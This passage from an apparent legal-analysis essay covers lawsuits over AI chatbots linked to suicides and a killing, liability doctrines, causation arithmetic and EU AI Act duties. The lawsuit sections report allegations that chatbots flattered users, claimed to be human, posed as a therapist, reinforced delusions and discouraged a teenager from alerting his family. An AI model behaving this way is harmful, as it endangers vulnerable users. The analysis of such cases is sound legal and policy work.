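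Small apps are easier to target legally, because nobody has to argue about foreseeability when a product exists to undress people, but they are harder to remove in practice. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on December 3, the day after the ban took effect, though one day is too short a time to judge the law. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reported that the Commission had demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms.

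## Deaths linked to ChatGPT and Character.AI: lawsuits by families and states

Grok altered photographs of women who had not asked it for anything, but in the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, the person who died was usually the user and had often confided in the chatbot for months. Families accuse the companies of building chatbots that make vulnerable people dependent on them and respond badly when a user is in danger. The companies deny that their products caused the deaths. Since the first such suit, in October 2024, dozens of plaintiffs and at least nine states have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

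### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, then rated for ages 12 and over, lets people chat with characters created by the company or other users. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises the allegations made by his mother, Megan Garcia. She alleged that the characters stammered, showed typing dots and often insisted that they were real people. One posed as a licensed therapist. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes romantically, and came to believe he was in love with one of them. He grew withdrawn, and his actual therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the character he believed he loved.

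Garcia also sued Google, where the app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed an earlier chatbot. In 2021 Google refused to release that chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and founded Character Technologies. In August 2024 Google licensed the start-up's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired them both. If Garcia had proved at trial that Google had already decided against releasing similar technology, this would have been good evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

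On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She had to assume at this stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so she made no finding on what caused Sewell's death.

Establishing the court's jurisdiction over the founders personally was harder. Garcia conceded that Florida's ordinary rules gave the court no power over them, and argued instead that the company was their alter ego. She had to show that they had controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, and that they had misused the corporate form in a way that injured her.

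In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without publishing the terms. Conway had already refused to let the company appeal early, so no higher court reviewed her order. Other judges may follow or ignore it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that interim victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope".

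### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. No court has tested their account, which comes mainly from the *First Amended Complaint* written by their lawyers, Edelson PC.

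The parents allege that within months ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant and drew him away from his family. They blame features of GPT-4o, the model he used. It remembered personal details between conversations, imitated human empathy, kept inviting another reply and was sycophantic, tending to agree with whatever the user expressed. They also allege that it discussed suicide methods with him. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to.

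Their most specific allegations concern the instructions OpenAI gave its models. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, it refused to discuss self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with instructions to give users who raised suicide a space "to feel heard and understood", never to "change or quit the conversation", and not to encourage self-harm. On February 12, 2025, OpenAI allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and ten times as many of his messages contained self-harm language.

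A jury could see the old rule as a feasible alternative design, because OpenAI had already used it. But the new instruction had a respectable purpose, since a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person feeling rejected, and crisis counsellors also try to keep people talking. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI could have combined the two approaches by having the chatbot continue the conversation, withhold anything about methods and keep urging the user to contact another person. The increase in Adam's use after February is consistent with the family's theory, but also with an illness that was getting worse for other reasons.

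The parents also allege that Altman and others cut safety testing short to launch GPT-4o sooner, and that managers overrode recommendations to delay. In the original complaint, they say testing took one week instead of the months OpenAI had planned. To win on this point, they would also have to show that fuller testing would have revealed the problem. OpenAI made that easier in August 2025, when it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Adam exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, and testers who tried only single questions would have missed such a weakness.

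The original complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet nobody intervened. OpenAI may be able to show that no employee ever saw those scores. That would help it against a charge of deliberate indifference but much less against one of negligence, because a company that uses software to detect self-harm content should reasonably decide who will respond when it flags a message.

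### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that, if anything could be called a cause of the death, Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to it. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbade using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

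OpenAI's argument from its terms of use is the weakest of these. A manufacturer generally has to allow for foreseeable misuse, as in the claims over Grok, and OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT and that some users were suicidal. Forbidding users to talk about suicide does little to protect them.

The referrals are better evidence for OpenAI because they suggest that the safeguards often worked. But they also suggest that the software repeatedly detected the danger, which makes it harder to explain why the conversations continued as they did. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts bear on causation and may be OpenAI's best argument. They don't defeat the claim by themselves, because a victim's existing vulnerability doesn't excuse a defendant's negligence, and a careless act can be a substantial cause of a death that also has other causes. His parents would still have to persuade a jury that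 he would probably have lived if OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and *Garcia* is the main precedent for treating a chatbot as one. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that Conway accepted Character.AI as a product for the claims in that case because they concerned specific design features. In the California litigation, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service".

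Judges have split on whether social media platforms are products or services. In 2023 a California state judge dismissed a claim against Facebook, reasoning that Facebook was more like a service. That November a federal judge in the same state declined to classify whole platforms and examined their functions one at a time. The second approach suits chatbots better. A missing age check or a memory that can't be switched off is part of the design, and a court can assess it without deciding whether ChatGPT as a whole is a product. This approach works less well for a single harmful sentence, because nobody at OpenAI wrote it.

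Still, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically viewed software as a service, so the families could lose the argument that chatbots are products. They would not necessarily lose the case. Two of the seven claims in *Raine* are for strict product liability, but the family has also claimed negligence, and service providers must take reasonable care too. Losing the argument would mainly make the family depend more on OpenAI's internal records.

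### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that its users have a constitutional right to receive what its chatbots write. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' free-speech rights, but she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. According to Legal Newsline, she said the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech.

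The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, called that analysis cursory and objected that Conway had started by presuming the output wasn't expressive. It warned that early decisions about a new medium can become the default for decades. The criticism is fair, because a chatbot's account of Stoic philosophy informs its reader as a book's would, and a government free to censor such output could control much of what people read.

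But protected speech can still be the subject of a lawsuit in some circumstances, and older cases suggest where a court might draw the line. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. A California appeals court rejected the claim, partly because Osbourne had recorded the song years earlier and wasn't interacting with any particular listener. The court contrasted this with the radio station in *Weirum*, which had urged teenagers on in real time. ChatGPT also responds in real time, to one person about his own situation. Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defence. If a person can be convicted for such words, it is hard to see why a company should have complete immunity for similar words from its software.

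The families' lawyers prefer to argue about design, since a rule that a chatbot must check ages or contact a parent doesn't depend on the ideas the chatbot expresses. That argument works for part of their case, but their strongest evidence is what ChatGPT wrote, and a jury can't judge the harm without reading it.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act poses a different obstacle. Congress passed it in 1996 so that websites wouldn't be liable as publishers of what other people post. A social network sued over a stranger's message encouraging suicide can often have the claim dismissed at once. The law doesn't protect content that a company helped create, and a chatbot company's model writes the replies to users' prompts. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute doesn't protect AI-generated text, but the Supreme Court didn't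 decide the question.

OpenAI's defence looks weak on the allegations in *Raine*. It would be stronger if ChatGPT had only quoted a web page or summarised the user's own words.

### What a company owes a user in crisis

The law doesn't usually require anyone to prevent a stranger's suicide. Hospitals and jailers have such a duty towards people in their care, and therapists towards their patients. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), pastors had counselled a 24-year-old man they knew was suicidal, and his parents sued after his death. California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who aren't therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. OpenAI can argue that the case for imposing a duty is even weaker for a general-purpose chatbot.

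The families' best reply is that OpenAI's product made matters worse, not merely that it failed to rescue anyone. A company that creates a danger owes reasonable care to the people it endangers. *Nally* would protect OpenAI if ChatGPT had listened passively, but it is much less help if ChatGPT discouraged a boy from letting his family find out.

Other plaintiffs were injured by a chatbot user or had a relative killed by one. A woman has sued in Florida over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. In California, a therapist who should recognise that a patient seriously threatens a particular person has to take reasonable steps to protect that person. Courts will probably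 hesitate to impose the same duty on a software company, since a therapist has perhaps 30 patients, knows them well and can judge whether a threat is real. If OpenAI warned the police about every violent fantasy, it would report many harmless users, such as novelists.

### The California cases and *Lyons*

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 California lawsuits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, into a single coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and that Adam Raine's parents opposed it. Coordination allows one judge to decide the common questions once and the two sides to exchange OpenAI's internal documents once. It also delays the families whose cases are furthest along. Murphy stayed every case until a trial judge took over, which stopped the Raines from asking the court to force OpenAI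 to disclose more.

The proceeding has almost tripled in size since then. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported a total of 33 suits on December 1, with Judge Ethan Schulman now presiding. More than 15 months after the Raines sued, a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

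In August 2025, in Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates blame ChatGPT, alleging that over hundreds of hours it reinforced his belief that his family and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him. Adams's estate sued in state court, and its case is now part of JCCP 5431. Soelberg's estate sued over his suicide in federal court, where that case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is proceeding separately.

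OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because it largely repeated the mother's case, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. He refused on April 13, 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he reasoned that a company may have known of the danger that users would harm themselves but not the danger that they would harm others, or the reverse. The two cases could therefore end differently. The ruling allows *Lyons* to continue alongside the state cases but doesn't address whether OpenAI was careless.

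The estate of the mother, Adams, seems to have the stronger moral claim, since she hadn't misused ChatGPT or accepted its terms. But her estate has to show that OpenAI should have foreseen violence by a user, whereas Soelberg's has to show only that OpenAI should have foreseen danger to the user himself. His estate also accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence. If a court accepted that description, OpenAI would find it harder to compare itself with the pastors in *Nally*.

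### A risk that rises from 10 to 13 per 100,000

Suppose that a family clears every other hurdle and has only statistics to prove causation. The following numbers are invented, and nobody has yet established the real ones. Among people who don't use a certain chatbot, 10 in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among otherwise identical people who do use it, 13 do. The probability that the chatbot caused a particular user's death is the extra risk divided by the total risk:

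(13 − 10) ÷ 13 = 3 ÷ 13 ≈ 23%

A civil plaintiff has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities, which means more than 50%. If the probability that the chatbot caused the death is 23%, she loses, and so does every other family with the same evidence. If the chatbot has 10 million such users, 1,300 of them would die by suicide in a year, and the company would pay no damages for the 300 deaths it caused.

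The result reverses abruptly once the risk more than doubles.

| Deaths per 100,000 users | Deaths among 10 million users | Caused by the chatbot | Probability for each death | Families who win on this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1,300 | 300 | 23% | None |
| 19 | 1,900 | 900 | 47% | None |
| 21 | 2,100 | 1,100 | 52% | All 2,100 |

In the second row, the company pays nothing for 900 deaths it caused, while in the last row it pays for 1,000 deaths it didn't cause. American courts have used this threshold in drug and chemical cases. In 1995 a federal appeals court applying California law required evidence that the drug Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of the birth defects it was claimed to have caused.

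The formula also assumes that the chatbot never saves anyone. Suppose that, per 100,000 users, it talks two people out of suicide and causes five other deaths. The total still rises from 10 to 13, but the chatbot caused five of the 13, or 38%. A company that says its product saves lives, as OpenAI might well do, therefore also implies that the net increase understates the deaths the product caused.

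The real figures would be hard to get. Lonely and depressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so users could have a higher suicide rate than non-users even if the chatbot did no harm. A fair comparison would need users and non-users who were alike to begin with.

### Chat logs and proportional damages

These plaintiffs usually have more than statistics, because they can often read every message between the user and the chatbot. A factory worker with cancer, by contrast, can't examine her tumour to find out which chemical caused it. In the invented example, the odds that the chatbot caused the death start at 3 to 10. If the logs contain an exchange five times as likely to appear when the chatbot caused the death as when it didn't, the odds become 15 to 10, a probability of 60%, and the family can win. An exchange more than about 3.3 times as likely would be enough.

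Chat logs vary in their value as evidence. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his father is one of the newer plaintiffs. He told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. That count proves little, since any long conversation about Greek philosophy would contain those words. In *Raine*, by contrast, the alleged exchange about leaving a sign for someone to find describes a specific way Adam Raine might have been saved and how ChatGPT helped close it off. If the full log confirms the exchange, I expect a jury would give it far more weight than any population figure.

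Chat logs record what the user and the chatbot wrote, but a jury still has to imagine what the user would have done without the chatbot. The company usually holds the complete logs, and the user may have deleted their copy.

A court could also replace the all-or-nothing rule with proportional damages. If damages in the example are $10 million per death, each of the 1,300 families would receive 3/13 of that, about $2.3 million. The company would pay $3 billion in total, the full damages for the 300 deaths it caused. That would give it the right incentive to make the chatbot safer, even though nobody knew which deaths those were.

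The drawback is that 1,000 families would receive money for deaths the company didn't cause, while the other 300 would get less than a quarter of their loss. The method also needs a trustworthy estimate of the extra risk. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court similarly divided liability among the makers of a drug by market share. But there the drug had caused the injuries, and only the manufacturer was in doubt. Setting damages in proportion to the probability that the product did any harm at all would extend that ruling considerably.

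### Nine states and the promise of safety

A state can avoid having to prove that a product harmed a particular person by suing over what the company told the public. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, the first state to do so, and its attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation, according to Rinkerman (2026). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits using the same outside lawyers and long identical passages.

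Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app and its description of ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. They accuse it of maintaining a false appearance of safety through its largely abandoned non-profit status and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also object to its collection of children's data and rogue agents.

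Consumer-protection law generally forbids businesses to mislead the public about something that matters to a purchase. The state usually doesn't have to identify anyone the claim injured, and a court can impose a penalty for each violation. Suppose the maximum is $5,000 and 40,000 parents in a state let a child use an app after reading a false assurance that it was safe. The penalty could reach $200 million, whether or not any child was harmed. A court could also issue an injunction that changes the product for everyone in the state, which awarding damages to a family can't do directly.

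Some of the states' allegations are better suited to this law than others. An age rating is a specific claim that a parent may rely on. "Trustworthy" is closer to ordinary advertising praise, which courts often excuse, and few parents chose ChatGPT because of a pledge about computing power. A company can also reduce its exposure to deception claims by promising less, without making its products safer. Penalties normally go to the state, so Adam Raine's parents would gain nothing directly from a victory in Iowa.

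The states have a recent model in the litigation against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In November 2025, a Los Angeles judge allowed juries to hear claims that social media companies had designed their platforms to addict young people (Bloomberg Law, *Social media giants must stand trial*, 2025). In March 2026, one of those juries found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the state's consumers about the safety of its platforms and imposed $375 million in penalties. Unlike the woman, the state did not have to prove that the apps had harmed a particular person.

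Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general in August. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that it may have made the attorneys general more eager to sue technology companies, and note that the new complaints repeat much of the case against Meta, including the claims about engagement and children's data. The similarity helps the states more with procedure than with proof, because they had years of Meta's internal research to work with, while their claims about what OpenAI knew will depend on OpenAI's own files.

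### What OpenAI can see and families can't

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

- Users with such signs: 0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million a week

It also estimated that 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures make it almost impossible for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't foresee users in distress after that date. They don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since a product with 800 million users will inevitably have many who are suicidal.

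OpenAI has added safeguards since Adam's death. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls that alert parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and it later added software that estimates a user's age. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In a test on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI wrote the standards and chose the conversations. Habib's family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone after he raised suicide in March 2026, when these changes were in place. Parental controls also depend on a parent seeing a reason to turn them on, and Habib's father told reporters that the family had never worried about ChatGPT.

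California has turned some of these precautions into legal duties. Under Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, the operator of a companion chatbot must have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law largely settles whether operators of the chatbots it covers have a duty, but the injured person still has to prove causation, and OpenAI could dispute that a general-purpose assistant is a "companion". From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they made, though that number won't show how many users the referrals helped.

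Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that AI developers have a duty to know about patterns of harm to their users. Users who read one exchange at a time can't easily notice that their beliefs have drifted over months, but the developer can find the pattern in data from many users. Lange compares the developer to a trustee or a doctor, who has power over someone who relies on them. A developer that could have detected a pattern of harm and didn't look has failed in its duty, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. If it claims that monitoring would cost too much, outsiders with access to its data and cost estimates should check the claim and be free to publish what they find.

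The invented suicide figures support his point about who can investigate. Suppose a developer gives a new safeguard to a million randomly chosen users and compares them with a million others for a year. It would expect about 130 deaths without the safeguard and, if the safeguard removed all of the extra risk, 100 with it. Even that difference would be barely large enough to distinguish from chance. No family or university could run such a study without the developer's help, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could run it many times over. It would need a lawful way to learn which users had died, and it would have to be willing to give everyone the safeguard as soon as the evidence favoured it.

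Lange's proposal is an ethical argument, and no court has adopted it. Legal scholars have long disputed whether technology companies can owe users a trustee's loyalty while also serving shareholders. Lange acknowledges that monitoring also has a drawback for users, because a company that watches for signs of delusion gains more power over them. Some users might stop confiding in the chatbot, including a few it would have persuaded to get help. But if the Raines are right about the 377 flags, OpenAI already scans conversations for signs of self-harm, so its users may already face many of these drawbacks without the protection that would justify them.

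## European Union law: duties before sale and liability after harm

The families suing OpenAI depend heavily on records that the company happened to keep. In the European Union, the AI Act will require developers of certain systems to create such records before sale, and a revised directive on product liability will let courts order companies to disclose evidence. But the two laws cover different harms, and neither will help some injured people much.

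Suppose a software company trains a model on past loans and sells it to a bank, which uses it to score car loan applicants. A woman who moved to the country three years ago gets a low score, and the bank turns her down, although she could easily have repaid.

### Why a credit-scoring system is high-risk

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. One annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and policing. One entry covers software that evaluates people's creditworthiness, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording.

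The developer of a listed system can argue that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer of a credit-scoring system can't use this argument, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, which includes credit scoring.

However, the act defines AI as systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, which leaves a gap. If a bank's staff chose the points for income or years at an address by hand, the scorecard would probably fall outside the act, however unfair the points were. New York's audit law has a similar gap. The Dutch childcare model would probably count as high-risk, because the act's list includes software that helps to grant or reclaim public benefits, but Robodebt probably wouldn't count as AI, because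 it used simple arithmetic.

### What the developer must do

The developer must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The process must include identifying known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reducing them through design where technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and the developer makes that judgement first.

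Before the sale, the developer must test the system against measures and thresholds it has defined in advance. Suppose it decides that the model may wrongly refuse at most 5% of creditworthy applicants in any group. Testing shows 4% for people born in the country and 9% for recent immigrants, so the model fails. This is better than having no threshold, as was the case for many of the streaming company's teams. But if the developer had chosen 10%, the same model would have passed. The act requires thresholds to be appropriate to the system's purpose but gives no figures.

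The developer must also examine its training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The problem in the woman's case might have started with this data, if the past loans included few recent immigrants. The act allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, under conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. New York's auditors, by contrast, often lack data on race and are not allowed to infer it.

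The technical documentation must explain the main design choices, what the system optimises for, how accurate it is for particular groups, and any potentially discriminatory effects. It must include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. These signatures would help with the problem of many hands, since an investigator could at least find out who had approved the 9%.

### Who checks the developer

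The developer then has to show that the system meets the requirements, through a conformity assessment. For credit scoring, the developer does this itself by checking its own quality management and documentation. It signs a declaration of conformity on its "sole responsibility", adds the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, and registers the system in an EU database. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*, this internal procedure applies to seven of the eight areas on the list. Only some biometric systems, such as those for remote identification, may need an outside assessor.

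As in Canada, the interested party fills in the form. European product law has long let manufacturers certify many ordinary goods themselves, and there may not be enough qualified outsiders to examine every hiring tool and credit model. But errors in these systems are harder to notice than many defects in ordinary goods, such as a broken toy, because a rejected applicant can't see that a model's assessment of her was wrong.

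The European version does include outside oversight. National regulators can demand the documentation and training data, and can get the source code if other tests have proved insufficient. They can order a company to correct a system or withdraw it from the market. The European Commission can also replace self-assessment with outside assessment for any of the seven areas, after considering how well the internal procedure has worked. These powers are substantial if regulators have enough staff to review the files before somebody complains.

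### Monitoring after the sale

Once the bank is using the system, the developer must collect and analyse data on how it performs. The developer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination in lending can qualify even though nobody is physically hurt. The American crash-reporting rules for automated cars have no equivalent provision for breaches of rights.

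After an incident, the developer must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later findings about the cause. That rule would be useful in a dispute like the one over Tesla's missing crash data. A weakness is that the reporting deadline starts running only when somebody notices the incident. When a bank turns one woman down, nobody will notice a problem unless the bank or the developer compares refusals across groups.

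The developer's duties also pass to the bank if the bank puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it in a way the developer hadn't planned for. The original developer must then give the bank technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A New York employer that leases hiring software has no such right against its vendor.

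### What the bank must do

As the deployer, the bank must follow the developer's instructions, make sure any data it supplies is relevant and representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must assign competent people to oversee the system and give them the authority to intervene. It must also tell the woman that it is using a high-risk AI system in a decision about her. If the bank has reason to think the system endangers people's rights, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the regulator.

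The one concession to banks is that they satisfy the general duty to monitor a system by complying with existing financial rules on internal governance. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but financial regulators wrote many of those rules to keep banks solvent, and a model that turns away some good customers from a small minority does little harm to solvency.

The bank also has to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists six required contents:

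- The bank's process for using the system
- How long and how often it will use the system
- The kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- The specific risks of harm to them
- How people will oversee the system
- What the bank will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its complaints procedure

The last item is the most valuable because it covers the treatment of people the model picked by mistake, which did much of the damage in the Dutch scandal. For the loan, an honest answer would have to explain how the woman can get someone to reconsider her application, and whether that person can overrule the score.

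Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must make these assessments for most listed systems. Deployers of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also make them. Other private companies are exempt, even when they use high-risk systems. A retailer that screens thousands of job applicants with AI therefore doesn't need to assess the effect on their rights, although the software's developer has its own duties.

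### If the assessment is poor

The bank submits its answers on a template to the regulator, which for lending is normally the financial supervisor. The supervisor knows the bank well and has real power over it, but may know less about discrimination than about capital requirements. The bank can start using the system without waiting for the supervisor to reply or approve the assessment.

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025), written for a Spanish consumer federation, describes the assessment as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. It reports concerns that the public is not guaranteed access to the assessment and that the bank need not consult experts or the people affected. Russo Botero and Scott want those people to take part and refusing deployment to remain a genuine option. As in San José, though, consultation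 may change little without outside pressure.

The penalties are a more serious weakness. The act sets maximum fines for breaching certain provisions, including the bank's general duties as a deployer but not Article 27. National governments must set penalties for any infringement, so a careless assessment could still lead to a fine, but its size will depend on the country. If the bank gives a misleading answer when the supervisor asks for more information, the maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

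A supervisor that sees a risk to people's rights can also evaluate the system and order changes, even if the system complies with the act. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation and, if it isn't enough, ask the supervisor to organise technical tests. A poor assessment might therefore lead to an investigation, but only if somebody reads it critically.

The maximum fine for breaching most other high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. The 2026 amendments extended this lower cap to somewhat larger firms, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as having fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

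| Company | Turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| Mid-sized developer | €150 million | €4.5 million | €4.5 million |
| Small developer | €10 million | €300,000 | €300,000 |

The lower limit stops a single fine from destroying a start-up, but it applies even if a small developer sells its model to several large banks and affects millions of applicants.

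### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments that added the ban on non-consensual intimate images, postponed them. The European Parliament adopted the text on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

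The compliance deadline is now December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used for credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

The official reason, given in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, was that delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a developer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. Without standards, each developer has to decide for itself what counts as representative data or an acceptable risk, and may learn years later that a regulator disagrees.

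That is a reasonable argument for some delay, but it is weaker for credit scoring than for medical devices. Credit-scoring developers assess their own systems, so a shortage of outside assessors can't delay them. They also don't need a European standard to compare refusal rates between groups or record who approved the model. Legislators could have started the simpler duties on time and postponed only those that depended on standards.

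The main objection to the delay is that it exempts many systems from the duties altogether. The act covers a high-risk system already on the market on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change.) The original act had the same exemption, but the Omnibus gives developers another 16 months to qualify for it.

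Suppose the bank installs its system in November 2027 and scores 120,000 applicants a year. A bank of that size scores 160,000 applicants during a 16-month delay. If it then keeps the exempt system for five more years, it scores another 600,000, so the exemption affects far more applicants than the postponement.

It also gives companies a reason to rush systems out before December 2027 and leave them alone afterwards. A developer that discovers a bias in 2029 and redesigns the model to remove it could bring the whole system under the act, but would stay exempt if it did nothing. Some protection for existing systems is fair, because their developers can't easily reconstruct old training records. But legislators could have required existing private systems to comply by a fixed date, as they did for public ones.

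### Which rules already apply

The act's prohibitions and its duties on developers of general-purpose models continue to apply after the Omnibus, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026).

| Rules | In force since |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Most transparency duties | August 2, 2026 |
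| Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on generating intimate images without consent | December 2, 2026 |

No regulator appears to have fined a company under the act so far. This is weak evidence of how well companies comply, because the duties most likely to produce cases about hiring, lending and welfare haven't taken effect, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only four months ago.

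The woman has some protection in the meantime. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and usually gives people a right to human review when it allows such decisions. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. New consumer credit rules, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, also let borrowers ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment and a review of the decision.

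### An injured person's claim

The AI Act doesn't provide compensation, but people harmed by a defective AI product can claim it under the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which revised the EU's 1985 rules on defective products. Liability is strict, though the injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

Suppose a man with diabetes buys an insulin pump in January 2027. Its software learns from his meals and blood sugar, and the manufacturer updates it over the internet. After an update in June, the pump gives him far too much insulin, and he spends two weeks in hospital.

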